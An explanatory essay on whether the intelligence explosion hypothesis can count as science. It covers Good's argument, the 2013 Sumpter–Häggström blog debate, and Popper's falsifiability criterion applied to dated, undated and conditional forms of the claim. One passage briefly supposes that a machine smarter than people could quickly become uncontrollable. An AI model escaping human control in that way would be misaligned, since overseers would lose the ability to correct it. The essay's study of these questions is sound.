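# Whether hypotheses about a future intelligence explosion can be scientific when they cannot be tested directly

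## What is the intelligence explosion hypothesis, and why can it not be tested directly?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, so that progress speeds up. Nobody has observed one. Some people who follow the field expect one within a few years, others find the growth it would need wildly implausible, and some critics have held that claims about it are not science. Their objection raises a question older than AI, which is whether a hypothesis can be scientific if nobody can yet check it against the event it describes.

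### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The usual form of the idea comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. The argument then runs:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
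2. So an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than its human builders could, and could produce a machine better than itself.
3. The new machine would be a better designer still, and the same reasoning applies to it.
4. So an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good (1962) gave an earlier, more down-to-earth version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. In this version, engineers start with a machine that has the mental potential of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential costs many times as much, and one with the potential of a baby Newton costs only slightly more than that. The engineers educate the baby Newton, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. At that point, Good expected "explosive" development in science, far faster than any science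 had developed before.

An explosion doesn't follow from these steps alone, although Good wrote in both versions that it "unquestionably" would. It also requires sustained gains from round to round. Suppose the first redesign adds half of the original machine's ability, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Every machine outdoes its designer, as Good supposed, but none ever reaches twice the ability of the first. Each round might also take longer than the one before.

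A process with a feedback loop can either fizzle or take off. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrated this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in a pile of uranium in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The outcome depends on a number k, roughly how many new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction cannot sustain itself if k is below 1, and the neutron count grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the shutdown 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as evidence that AI behaves like uranium.

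In current versions of the hypothesis, an intelligence explosion could happen without a single machine that outclasses everybody. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and this workforce then produces better AI systems. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They also list frictions that could hold the loop back, such as running out of easy discoveries and a shortage of computing power for experiments. Economists have built mathematical models of the balance between the loop and these frictions.

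### Why there is no direct test yet

A direct test of a hypothesis checks whether the predicted event occurs. To test "this dough will rise" directly, a baker leaves the dough for two hours and looks. An indirect test checks the hypothesis's premises or its other consequences, as when the baker first stirs the yeast into warm water to see whether it foams.

An intelligence explosion, if one ever happens, lies in the future, so nobody can observe it yet. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) wrote in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that AI predictions at the time concerned a machine that nobody had built or planned in detail, which left little room for the usual cycle of hypothesis, prediction and test. Researchers also cannot rerun the history of AI the way a chemist can repeat a reaction.

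Part of this has changed, because AI systems now do a good deal of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. By this estimate Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in the last year by as much as would earlier have taken two, and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the acceleration. (Salvaggio is sceptical, and notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.)

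The intelligence explosion hypothesis is that each speed-up in research produces further speed-ups. AI could double the pace of research once without this happening, so observing a single speed-up does not directly test the hypothesis. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold at which speed-ups would produce further ones.

Researchers also differ on what would count as an intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes the claim to be that growth in machine intelligence keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A burst that fit three years of progress into six months and then faded would be an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by Thorstad's. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a still stricter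 definition, which requires the growth rate of AI technology to keep rising while computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Formally, this definition concerns what happens as the level of technology goes to infinity, so taken literally, no finite record could settle whether it had been met. In practice, companies also keep buying computers, so even after a dramatic acceleration, researchers would have to work out how much of it came from the loop.

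### Three forms of the hypothesis

Whether an observation could refute the hypothesis depends heavily on how it is worded. A statement is falsifiable if an observation someone could in principle make would rule it out. For example, "The bus never leaves before 8:15" is falsifiable because a single departure at 8:14 would refute it.

No finite wait can refute the undated claim that an intelligence explosion will happen some day, though a single explosion would verify it. If 2100 passes without one, an explosion may still come in 2101 or 2500. The claim has the same logical form as "unicorns exist", an example in *Karl Popper*, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the philosopher who made falsifiability central to the definition of science. Failing to find a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none in another.

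The undated claim is still open to criticism. Few people would wait to see whether somebody will some day build a perpetual motion machine, because the conservation of energy, a universal law that has survived many tests, rules it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* treats "there is no perpetual motion machine" as another way of stating that law. A comparable law about machine intelligence would rule out the undated claim in the same way, but nobody has established one. Good allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it does not.

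The intelligence explosion hypothesis becomes falsifiable when it includes a date. "An intelligence explosion will happen by 2100" is falsifiable today, because a claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it, even if nobody can make that observation yet. This claim can't be refuted until the end of 2100, though it could be confirmed sooner. Predictions with nearer dates can be settled earlier. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, which can be checked in four years.

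Good's predicted dates have passed without an intelligence explosion. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In his 1965 paper, in a passage that appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century and lead to an explosion. People kept using his argument after the dates passed, which was legitimate because the argument doesn't depend on a date. But this also means that a missed date does little to count against the hypothesis when it is stated without one.

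The wording "more probable than not" also makes the failure count less against the forecast. If one forecaster had put the chance at 60% and another at 10%, they would have given probabilities of 40% and 90% to the outcome that occurred, so it favours the more sceptical forecaster by a factor of a little over two. That is evidence against the first forecaster's view, but not a refutation. Judging forecasts of this kind requires many of them.

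The conditional claim is that if AI systems take over AI research, and the returns to that research are high enough, then progress will accelerate. Good's argument was already conditional, since it concerned what would follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. Refuting the claim directly would require a case in which both conditions held and progress did not accelerate, and nobody can currently create one. People can still examine parts of the claim by measuring how much of the research AI systems carry out and estimating how much progress results from a given increase in research effort.

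If one of the conditions turned out not to hold, the conditional claim could still be true, just as "if it rains, the match is off" can be true on a dry day. But we would lose this reason for expecting an explosion, and people usually want to know whether to expect one.

If "high enough" only means "high enough to make progress accelerate", the claim is true by definition and no observation bears on it. The threshold therefore has to be defined independently of the acceleration. Tadepalli derives one from a model of AI research in which an explosion occurs if and only if two rates of return both exceed 1. One concerns efficiency (how much research AI systems deliver per unit of computing power), and the other concerns capability (the share of research tasks they can do at all).

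Within the model, the step from those conditions to acceleration is a deduction, so the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. For example, if every shop in the street closes on Sundays and the bakery is in the street, then the bakery closes on Sundays. Tadepalli's values for the two rates come from past AI progress, and applying them to the future takes induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Induction supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. If the bakery has closed every Sunday this year, it will probably close next Sunday. To assess the conditional claim, we therefore need evidence about whether the model describes AI research well and whether the values will hold.

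People can sometimes predict a runaway process that has no precedent. Before anyone had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, Fermi calculated that his pile should go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, and when the pile was run, the reaction did sustain itself, as he expected. But Fermi understood neutrons and uranium, whereas Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands comparably well how hard it is to improve a thinking machine. He also thinks people probably cannot know when an intelligence explosion would happen.

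### Four separate questions

Someone who dismisses the hypothesis as unscientific may mean that it is not the kind of claim science deals with, that there is little evidence for it, that it is probably false, or that nobody should spend money or political effort on it. It is often hard to tell which they mean.

Only the complaint about the kind of claim concerns demarcation, the problem of telling science from non-science and pseudoscience (for example, weather forecasts from horoscopes). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that whether a theory is scientific does not depend on whether it is true or useful, or on how far anyone is justified in believing it. A weather forecast can be scientific even if it turns out to be wrong.

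The probability of a claim is also different from the amount of evidence behind that probability. Someone who has never tossed a particular bent coin may put the chance of heads at 50%. If they then toss it a thousand times and get five hundred heads, their estimate is still 50%, but they have far better evidence for it. How much attention a possibility deserves depends on the stakes and the resources required as well as on its likelihood. For example, people insure houses that will probably never burn down because a fire would be such a large loss.

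In a dispute over whether the topic was scientific, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) defended its scientific standing in *No nonsense* but said he was agnostic about how likely an intelligence explosion was. Thorstad also accepts that evidence can bear on the hypothesis, but he argues that the evidence is poor and the probability low. He grants that his reasons do not show an explosion to be physically impossible.

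The four questions have different answers when applied to Tadepalli's result. The claim that AI research now meets both conditions for an explosion is falsifiable, because better data could show that either rate of return is clearly below 1. The evidence for the claim is weak, since the central estimate for the efficiency return is barely above 1, at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and published estimates of the underlying rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in 49% of the model's simulated draws. That figure should probably not be read as anyone's overall odds, because the model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing power for experiments or training would stop the process.

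None of these numbers determines what governments or funders should do. Chan and colleagues acknowledge much uncertainty but still want policymakers to act urgently because the stakes are so high. Someone could accept all of Tadepalli's estimates and still prefer to spend the money on what Thorstad calls better-evidenced issues, such as bias in AI systems.

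## How did the dispute over its scientific status begin?

All four of these questions came up in October 2013, when two mathematicians in Sweden argued about the intelligence explosion for four days on a blog. The blog belonged to Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Readers often told him that he gave far too much credit to wild ideas about the future, so he invited a sceptic, David Sumpter, professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, to write a guest post.

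### The chariot and the flying bombers

In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, Sumpter (2013) admitted that he hadn't fully reviewed the literature. He had read Luke Muehlhauser's book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* and looked through some work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. He saw no logical mistake in Muehlhauser's or Bostrom's arguments, but he objected that they had no connection to anything anyone had observed, and he called such arguments "nonsense".

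He explained the word with a story. Someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago sees a wheeled chariot for the first time and imagines that some other power might replace the horses, that tracks might cover the planet, and that chariots might even fly and drop bombs that wipe out whole cities. The neighbours call this nonsense and point out that there is a harvest to bring in. So the visionary goes back to work, wonders whether a chariot could carry crops, and builds a four-wheeled wagon.

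Sumpter sides with the neighbours even though the visionary was right about the bombers, because one passing chariot gave nobody a good reason to expect flying bombers rather than many other possible futures. Similarly, someone who picks the winning lottery number has made a true prediction without having grounds for it. On this view, a forecast is only as good as the support it had when the forecaster made it, even if it later comes true.

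Sumpter also put the point in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for working out how probable a model is in the light of data. Call the forecast of flying bombers M1 and the forecast of a four-wheeled waggon M2. Given the sight of the chariot, he argued,

P(M2 | Data) ≫ P(M1 | Data),

which means that M2 is far more probable than M1. The bomber forecast depends on a great many unknowns, and once we average over all the values they might take, little probability remains for it, unless we were strongly convinced of it to begin with.

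The mathematics adds less than it seems to. Bayes' theorem is useful for choosing between competing accounts of the same data, but the waggon and the bombers weren't competing accounts, since both came to exist. If nobody could build bombers without first building something like a waggon, then bombers can't have been more probable than waggons, but this doesn't show how improbable they were.

Sumpter's criterion for science, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that scientists make models, test the predictions against data and revise the models. He didn't mind whether they called themselves Bayesians or followers of Popper, or whether they leaned towards deduction or induction, as long as they kept going back and forth between reasoning and observation. His examples of questions that meet this criterion include whether a person-sized robot can walk for two minutes in a gusty wind without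 falling over, and whether anyone can predict the climate some years ahead within a reasonable margin of error. He thought scientists already work on these questions because they can test their answers. He had no objection to people discussing an intelligence explosion for fun, as they might watch *The Matrix* or visit a Tarot reader, but he wanted it kept apart from serious science.

### Häggström's reply

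Häggström answered the next day in *No nonsense*. He found two claims in Sumpter's post, that an intelligence explosion is not a scientific topic and that one is very unlikely. Neither claim implies the other. He pointed out in a footnote that they are hard to reconcile, because if the topic lies outside science, so does the claim that an explosion is unlikely.

He accepted the loop of reasoning and observation as a fair criterion but denied that all discussion of an intelligence explosion fails it. He argued that people who think about the subject use data, such as Moore's law (the exponential growth of hardware performance), the fact that nature has produced intelligent life at least once, and research on biases in human thinking. None of these implies an explosion, but all inform the theory, and researchers can refine or revise them.

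An obvious objection is that nobody doubts the data about computer chips, and that the bold hypothesis at the far end is what needs a test. Häggström met it with a comparison between three hypotheses:

- **C1:** An intelligence explosion is likely to happen around 2100.
- **C2:** If the world follows A2, one of the emission scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the average global temperature in 2100 will likely be at least 3°C above its pre-industrial level.
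- **C3:** A newborn baby immersed in fuming nitric acid for 30 minutes will not survive.

The argument that Häggström (2013) built on them runs as follows:

1. Science is a loop of reasoning and observation, as Sumpter proposed.
2. The reasoning may be deductive as well as inductive.
3. Nobody can test C2 directly today. Climate scientists deduce it, by way of models, from things they can observe and test more directly, such as the greenhouse effect, the carbon cycle and the feedback from water vapour.
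4. No serious thinker denies that C2 is a scientific hypothesis.
5. So a hypothesis that nobody can test directly may still be scientific, if it follows from premises that people can test.
6. C1 is related to testable premises in the same way.
7. So the lack of a direct test is no reason to call C1 unscientific.

Häggström included C3 for readers who would reject step 4 and dismiss climate projections as speculation. As far as he knew, nobody had ever tested C3 directly, and he hoped nobody would, but chemistry and human physiology leave no real doubt about it. C3 therefore shows that a hypothesis can be close to certain without a direct test.

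Step 6 is the weak point because Häggström moved from C2 to C1 "by the same token", without writing out a deduction that ends in C1. His three kinds of data don't supply one, since someone could accept all of them and consistently expect no explosion by 2100 or ever. But he was answering the claim that the whole topic fails the criterion, and to rebut that he needed only to show that people could build such a deduction and test its premises. He also conceded that C2 is incomparably better supported, which he attributed to the field being young. It remains open whether the climate comparison holds despite this concession, and how much of the support for a deduction's premises carries over to its conclusion.

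Häggström took Sumpter's case for the second claim to be that an explosion is much harder to bring about than a steady robot, and is therefore much less probable. He replied that success at a much harder task can be nearly as likely, and gave the example of a half marathon he planned to run in Gothenburg the following May. He had finished the race in all 16 of his previous attempts. Running all 21,097.5 metres is many times harder than running the first 500, but he put his chances at about 0.97 for the whole race and 0.995 for the first 500 metres.

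A commenter, Anders M., thought the example too easy, since the race is much the same 500 metres run 42 times, and he preferred the example of rocketry. In 1919 Robert Goddard, then the best rocket builder, could hardly make a rocket fly straight for ten metres, and a sceptic might have concluded that a trip to the Moon was absurdly improbable. Fifty years later people went to the Moon. Technology accumulates, so the difficulty of today's step is a poor guide to the odds of a distant one. Anders M. claimed only that nobody could have known the odds of a Moon landing in 1919, not that it had been likely.

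Häggström didn't claim to know the odds of an intelligence explosion either. He called estimating them a deep and difficult problem, though a probability that is hard to estimate need not be small. He quoted the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who argued that technology is so hard to forecast because a Stone Age planner who could foresee the wheel would already know how to build one.

### What changed in the comments

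Sumpter's first response was conciliatory. He wrote that the two of them agreed on the topic's scientific status. He now placed hypotheses on a spectrum according to how much data supports them, and used "nonsense" for anything below a threshold. The threshold matters when funders have to divide limited research money. A funder who says that an intelligence explosion "sounds like nonsense" means that the idea has little empirical grounding. Sumpter added that there is also an upper threshold, which C3 would fail because, even apart from the ethics, nobody should pay for an experiment with such a predictable outcome.

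His use of the nitric acid example was clever, but it works against his argument. If C3 fails the funding test because we already know the answer, then a hypothesis can fail that test and still be scientific. Funders can use the threshold to decide what to pay for, but it doesn't determine whether a hypothesis is scientific.

Häggström welcomed the milder position. He supported climate research but thought it sensible to spend something on other threats to civilisation too. He estimated, without giving a calculation, that climate research received at least 1,000 times as much money as research on an intelligence explosion, and probably far more. Sumpter, who also gave no calculation, replied that the probability of a model tends to fall exponentially as data become scarcer, so 1,000 was a small number.

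Sumpter also denied having called an explosion unlikely, since he had written that he didn't know whether the idea was true. Häggström's misreading was somewhat understandable, because the original post compared the idea with forecasts that are improbable given the data. The misunderstanding came partly from the word "model", and Sumpter's explanation of it contains his best argument.

Sumpter explained that a hypothesis is the statement someone wants to test, such as "this robot will still be standing in two minutes". A model is the understanding of the process that they use to judge how probable the hypothesis is. A prediction about Häggström's half marathon can use a good model, based on his own races and those of many similar runners, which also gives sensible answers for 500 metres or a full marathon. For an intelligence explosion, Sumpter could start from bio-engineering, an extrapolation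 of Moore's law, or the programs that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but he saw no way to choose among the many possible models. He said each would have many parameters that he couldn't estimate from existing data, and only some would predict an explosion. Häggström had challenged him to work on the substance, and Sumpter answered that he would love to, but there was nothing substantive to work on.

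The half marathon example shows that difficulty doesn't imply improbability, but it doesn't help estimate the chance of an explosion, because nobody has a record of 16 earlier explosions. Nobody in 2013 should therefore have been confident about the odds, but the subject could still be scientific. Scientists often start with several models and look for observations that would distinguish between them. Parameters can also become easier to estimate. Tadepalli's figure for the efficiency return, published 13 years later, is an attempt to estimate one of them, though it is still very uncertain.

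Häggström found it immodest of Sumpter to conclude from his own lack of ideas that nobody else could have any. He recommended Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as the best data-informed theorising he knew of in the area. Sumpter thought the same paper was a prime example of the problem, with little data, a lot of theory and "historical name-dropping". An outline of the paper, *New report*, helps explain why they differed so much. It describes a tentative method for formalising theories of an intelligence explosion and stating how each relates to historical experience, so that evidence could rule some of them out. Häggström gave the paper credit for planning the loop that Sumpter had asked for, but Sumpter wanted results.

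By then Sumpter had taken back much of his concession. He wrote that an intelligence explosion was "still nonsense and (at present) unscientific". The words in brackets soften the verdict by making it depend on the evidence, which can change. He thought it was up to Häggström to produce the data, and suggested a visit to a machine learning conference, where he said researchers would confirm that computer science was in something of a crisis, with little progress and much charlatanism. That description now looks wrong, since machine learning systems carry out a good deal of AI research. But by the standard of the Mesopotamian story, later events can't settle whether he judged the evidence of 2013 correctly.

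Häggström asked what Sumpter meant by data. He said he had listed data that inform theories, but that no data conclusively showed an explosion to be possible and likely, which was why the question was still open. Sumpter meant the first kind, and thought the theorists had too little of it and had handled it carelessly. He would tell his PhD students to get such data right before reasoning from it to anything as remote as an intelligence explosion.

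Sumpter's example of how to do science was Charles Darwin, who sailed round the world for five years and talked to farmers about breeding before he sketched a tree of life. Sumpter suggested comparing the balance between careful discussion of data and theory in *On the Origin of Species* with the balance in an article on the intelligence explosion. He added that brain scans, genetics, behavioural studies and learning algorithms had produced vast amounts of material for researchers to use. Anyone who looked into it would find many small unanswered questions, and he thought the science lay in those questions.

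Sumpter's test is rough. He had named general relativity among the great successes of modelling, and Einstein's papers on it contain far more mathematics than data. But the theory also explained a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit and gave its correct size, and no theory of an intelligence explosion had done anything comparable. Sumpter's complaint is more convincing as a demand that theories explain observations in this way than as a rule about page counts.

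### Häggström's diagnosis

On the Friday afternoon the two men agreed to disagree. Sumpter had accepted that scientists could emphasise either deduction or induction, and Häggström suggested that he and Sumpter might disagree about how far scientists could favour deduction. Häggström was willing to go further when the question was enormously important and he could see no other way to make progress.

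Häggström (2013) had considered similar questions a week before the exchange, when he reviewed a long debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In his account, Hanson preferred to extend past trends, while Yudkowsky combined mechanisms to deduce things that nobody had seen. Hanson's trend rested on three jumps in the growth rate of the economy, broadly understood, which came with the modern human brain, farming and industry. As a statistician, Häggström thought that induction was also unreliable here, because three jumps were too few and Hanson offered too little mechanism to explain why the pattern should continue.

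The diagnosis is probably only partly right. C3 is almost pure deduction from established science, and Sumpter's only complaint about it was that it was too predictable to fund. He objected instead to deduction from premises that nobody had measured properly. So the two men seem to have differed mainly over how well tested premises must be before they are worth reasoning from at length. The importance of the question, which Häggström appeals to, is a good reason to study an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't make the conclusions of a long deduction more reliable.

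A commenter called AlphaCeph attributed the disagreement to a norm among scientists against grand theorising. AlphaCeph argued that the norm has served most fields well, because scientists lose little by waiting until the details are known. But waiting would be dangerous if the first machine smarter than people could quickly become uncontrollable, so people like Häggström wanted permission to break the norm. Häggström at first thought he needed nobody's permission, but then agreed, because scientists like Sumpter influence who gets research money and he was doing this work in his spare time.

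### Later statements

Häggström (2016) restated the case in *Here Be Dragons* (pages 152 to 154), with the same three kinds of data and the same comparison with climate science. *Harbingers of Doom*, a hostile series of posts about the book on Debunking Denialism, attacked each kind of data. It objected that Häggström had played down Moore's law elsewhere in the book. It also argued that the existence of intelligent life fits a very slow development of machine intelligence, or no explosion at all, just as well as it fits an explosion, in the same way that the existence of rats is no evidence that two-ton rats may exist one day. Finally, it argued that the research on biases might count against the people who predict an explosion, because they could have those biases themselves.

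Sumpter's loop requires that observations could lead people to revise the hypothesis itself, and the three kinds of data don't show how that would happen. Häggström could fairly answer that he had offered the data to show that the subject isn't cut off from observation, and had said that no single item implies an explosion. But astrology would also meet that standard, since astrologers use accurate tables of planetary positions.

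The same critic held that the burden of proof lies with those who call the topic scientific. Häggström (2017) took up a related question after an argument with two Gothenburg colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi. They disputed that people might build superintelligent machines within a century or so, and by his account dismissed all the evidence for it as "mere logical possibility". He wrote that they were in effect treating the opposite view as correct until somebody built such a machine. An equally stubborn opponent could assume that superintelligence is within reach by 2100 until somebody shows an insurmountable obstacle. Häggström thought both attitudes arbitrary and wanted the two hypotheses to carry the same burden. In 2013 he had granted that it was up to him to show Sumpter some data. The two positions are consistent, because anyone who says that evidence exists should produce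 it, even though saying that something won't happen is also a claim about the world.

In 2017 Häggström still declined to say which hypothesis was true, but he has since become far more worried. In a talk titled *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's most fateful question"), he ranked the handling of AI as larger and more urgent than any other such question, including climate change (Häggström, 2025). On the forum LessWrong, he announced in 2025 that he had "finally converted from academic scientism to rationality". He also wrote there that he now worries mainly about whether people alive today will survive into the 2030s and 2040s. His 2013 argument doesn't depend on this change of mind, because he designed it to hold whether or not an intelligence explosion is likely.

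## Does a hypothesis have to be falsifiable to be scientific?

Sumpter asked only that scientists keep going back and forth between reasoning and observation. Other critics of AI forecasts use a sharper test from the philosopher Karl Popper, which says that a claim is not science if no observation could refute it. Popper's own version is more lenient than people who use it often suppose, and its result depends on how the intelligence explosion hypothesis is worded. Some philosophers think falsifiability is the wrong test.

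### Popper's criterion

Popper took up the problem in Vienna in 1919. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalled that his friends who admired Marx, Freud or the psychologist Alfred Adler saw confirmations of their favourite theory everywhere. He once described to Adler a child who didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, though he had never seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler could now presumably add this case to the thousand.

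Popper worried that no behaviour could count against Alfred Adler's psychological theory. The theory could explain why a man pushes a child into the water by saying he needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime. It could also explain why a man jumps in to save the child by saying he needs to prove that he dares to do that.

Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so that stars close to the sun should look slightly out of place during an eclipse. Before Einstein, everybody would have expected a different result. If Arthur Eddington's expedition had found no such shift in 1919, that would have counted heavily against the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it came from a risky prediction.

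In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) made falsifiability the criterion for separating scientific statements from non-scientific ones. Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, defined a statement as falsifiable if and only if it logically contradicts at least one possible report of an observable event. The report doesn't have to be true. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because it contradicts the false report that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in Vienna's Volksgarten between 10 and 11 on the morning of 16 May 1934.

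A single example would prove "some swan is not white", just as one would prove "unicorns exist", but no number of white swans would refute it. Its negation, "all swans are white", can be refuted by a single swan of another color, so on Popper's criterion a sentence can be scientific while its negation is not. Popper accepted this, and classed statements like "there are white ravens" as non-empirical, or "metaphysical", when they stand alone and set no limits of place or time.

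An existence claim that nobody can test when it stands alone may still add testable content to a theory that contains it. Popper's example is hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. The periodic table implied that such an element existed, but by his account every search failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom.

Popper also insisted that falsifiability is a purely logical matter, so a forecast for 2100 can be falsifiable long before anybody can check it. Emil Karlsson, who wrote the hostile posts on Debunking Denialism about Häggström's book, gives the example of a claim about a comet that will be visible only in 2120. Neither he nor Häggström can test the claim, but it is still falsifiable.

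Karlsson goes too far when he treats "not all ravens are black" in the same way. He accuses Häggström of confusing practical obstacles with fundamental ones by calling the sentence unfalsifiable. But the sentence means that at least one raven, somewhere and at some time, is not black, and Popper used almost the same sentence as an example of a claim that no observation can refute. The comet claim differs because it specifies when to look.

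### What the criterion implies for an intelligence explosion

The table shows the results for the three forms of the hypothesis (undated, dated and conditional) and for the sceptic's denial of the undated form.

| Claim | Could observations prove it? | Could observations refute it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An explosion will happen some day | Yes | No |
| No explosion will ever happen | No | Yes |
| An explosion will happen by 2100 | Yes | Yes, once 2100 is over |
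| Whenever AI takes over AI research and returns exceed a stated threshold, progress accelerates | No | Yes |

Popper would have called the undated claim that an explosion will happen metaphysical, but he thought that an untestable idea could be important and could become testable later. In his view, nearly all scientific theories grew out of myths. His criterion still gives an odd result when two people disagree about whether an explosion will ever happen, because only the one who says "never" is making a scientific claim.

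A prediction that an intelligence explosion will happen by a given date is more falsifiable the nearer the date is. A prediction of an explosion by 2030 would be false if none had happened by 2100, but also if the first happened between 2030 and 2100. Popper thought that a theory is better the more it forbids.

Häggström's C1 is harder to falsify because it says only that an explosion is "likely" around 2100, and no single outcome contradicts a probability. Popper needed an extra rule for such claims, that scientists should treat a probability estimate as false if they find deviations from it that they can reproduce. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo quotes this rule in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018), on her blog Error Statistics. The rule can't be applied to C1, because nobody could rerun the years around 2100 to see how often an explosion occurs. C2, Häggström's climate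 projection, also says "likely" and has the same problem, so this difficulty doesn't distinguish the two.

The conditional claim best meets the standard of falsifiability, as long as its threshold doesn't make it true by definition. It has the form of a natural law, so one clear counterexample would refute it.

### What to blame for a missed date

Theories are hard to refute conclusively because, as the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out, a hypothesis rarely yields a prediction without auxiliary assumptions. If a hypothesis H and an assumption A together imply a prediction P, and P turns out false, then at least one of H and A is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

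Good's missed date is a simple case, if we set aside that he only called his prediction more probable than not:

- **H:** Once people build an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion follows.
- **A:** People will build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.
- **P:** An intelligence explosion will begin before the end of the twentieth century, or soon after.

P failed, and people who still used Good's argument kept H and dropped A. A was false whether or not H was true, because nobody had built the machine. The failure also counted against any reasons Good had for believing A.

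The same move becomes suspicious when people make it every time. According to the expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", whatever year one asks. If people keep postponing the date, the prediction can never fail. Popper accepted that people can always rescue a theory by adding an assumption or reinterpreting its terms, but he thought that doing so lowers or destroys the theory's scientific status. He accused Marx's followers of this. In his view, Marx had made testable predictions about the coming revolution, and when they failed, his followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

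Some rescues of a theory are good science, however. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted path, they kept Newton's theory of gravity and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet pulling on it. They calculated where another planet should be, and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and general relativity eventually explained the anomaly. The Vulcan proposal was respectable even though it failed, because astronomers could work out from it where to look.

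Debunking Denialism concludes from the Uranus case that people should accept a new assumption only if it makes the main hypothesis more falsifiable. Karlsson adds that people can test an auxiliary assumption separately, under conditions that supporters and opponents both accept. Suppose somebody predicts an explosion by 2030, none happens, and the forecaster blames a shortage of research compute. Replying that it will just take longer would give others nothing to check, but blaming compute is useful if the forecaster says how much would have been enough, because others can then check what happens when a company has that much.

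Popper's answer to such evasions was that anyone who wants a theory to count as scientific should be able to say what observations would make them give it up. It would be reasonable to ask the same of people who are sure that no intelligence explosion is coming.

### Vulgopopperianism

Häggström thought that some people who insist that scientific hypotheses must be falsifiable were using Popper to win arguments, and in 2017 he called this practice "vulgopopperianism". Vulgopopperians know some Popper and are fond of the asymmetry between "all swans are white", which one black swan can refute, and "some swans are not white", which no number of white swans can refute. Given any two rival hypotheses, they find some asymmetry that puts nearly all the burden of proof on the one they dislike, and they take the other for granted until someone meets that burden conclusively.

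Häggström's example uses two hypotheses about superintelligence, meaning machines with vastly greater general intelligence than people. An intelligence explosion isn't part of either hypothesis, though it would be one way to reach superintelligence.

- **H1:** Superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not reach it by 2100 except perhaps by extreme luck.
- **H2:** Superintelligence is relatively easy, and is within reach by 2100 if technological progress continues unhampered.

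According to Häggström, Lappin and Dubhashi argued at a seminar in May 2016 as if only building a superintelligent machine could refute H1, just as only producing a non-white swan could refute "all swans are white". Ray Kurzweil had proposed scanning a human brain and copying its computational structure to faster hardware. Häggström wrote that Lappin and Dubhashi dismissed this whole proposal after mentioning one potential complication.

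Häggström's stubborn opponent makes the reverse argument, accepting H2 until somebody demonstrates an insurmountable obstacle. One such obstacle would be a mathematical proof that no method of finding the right design beats blind search through an astronomical number of candidates.

The mirror image works because H1 and H2 resemble the swan sentences less than they seem to. Both contain a date, so the passage of time bears on them, and both contain an escape clause. A defender of H1 can call it extreme luck if someone builds a superintelligence in 2090, and a defender of H2 can say that regulation hampered progress if 2100 passes without one. In any case, the asymmetry between the swan sentences concerns which observations would settle the matter. It is not a guide to what to believe in the meantime, and Popper did not intend it as one.

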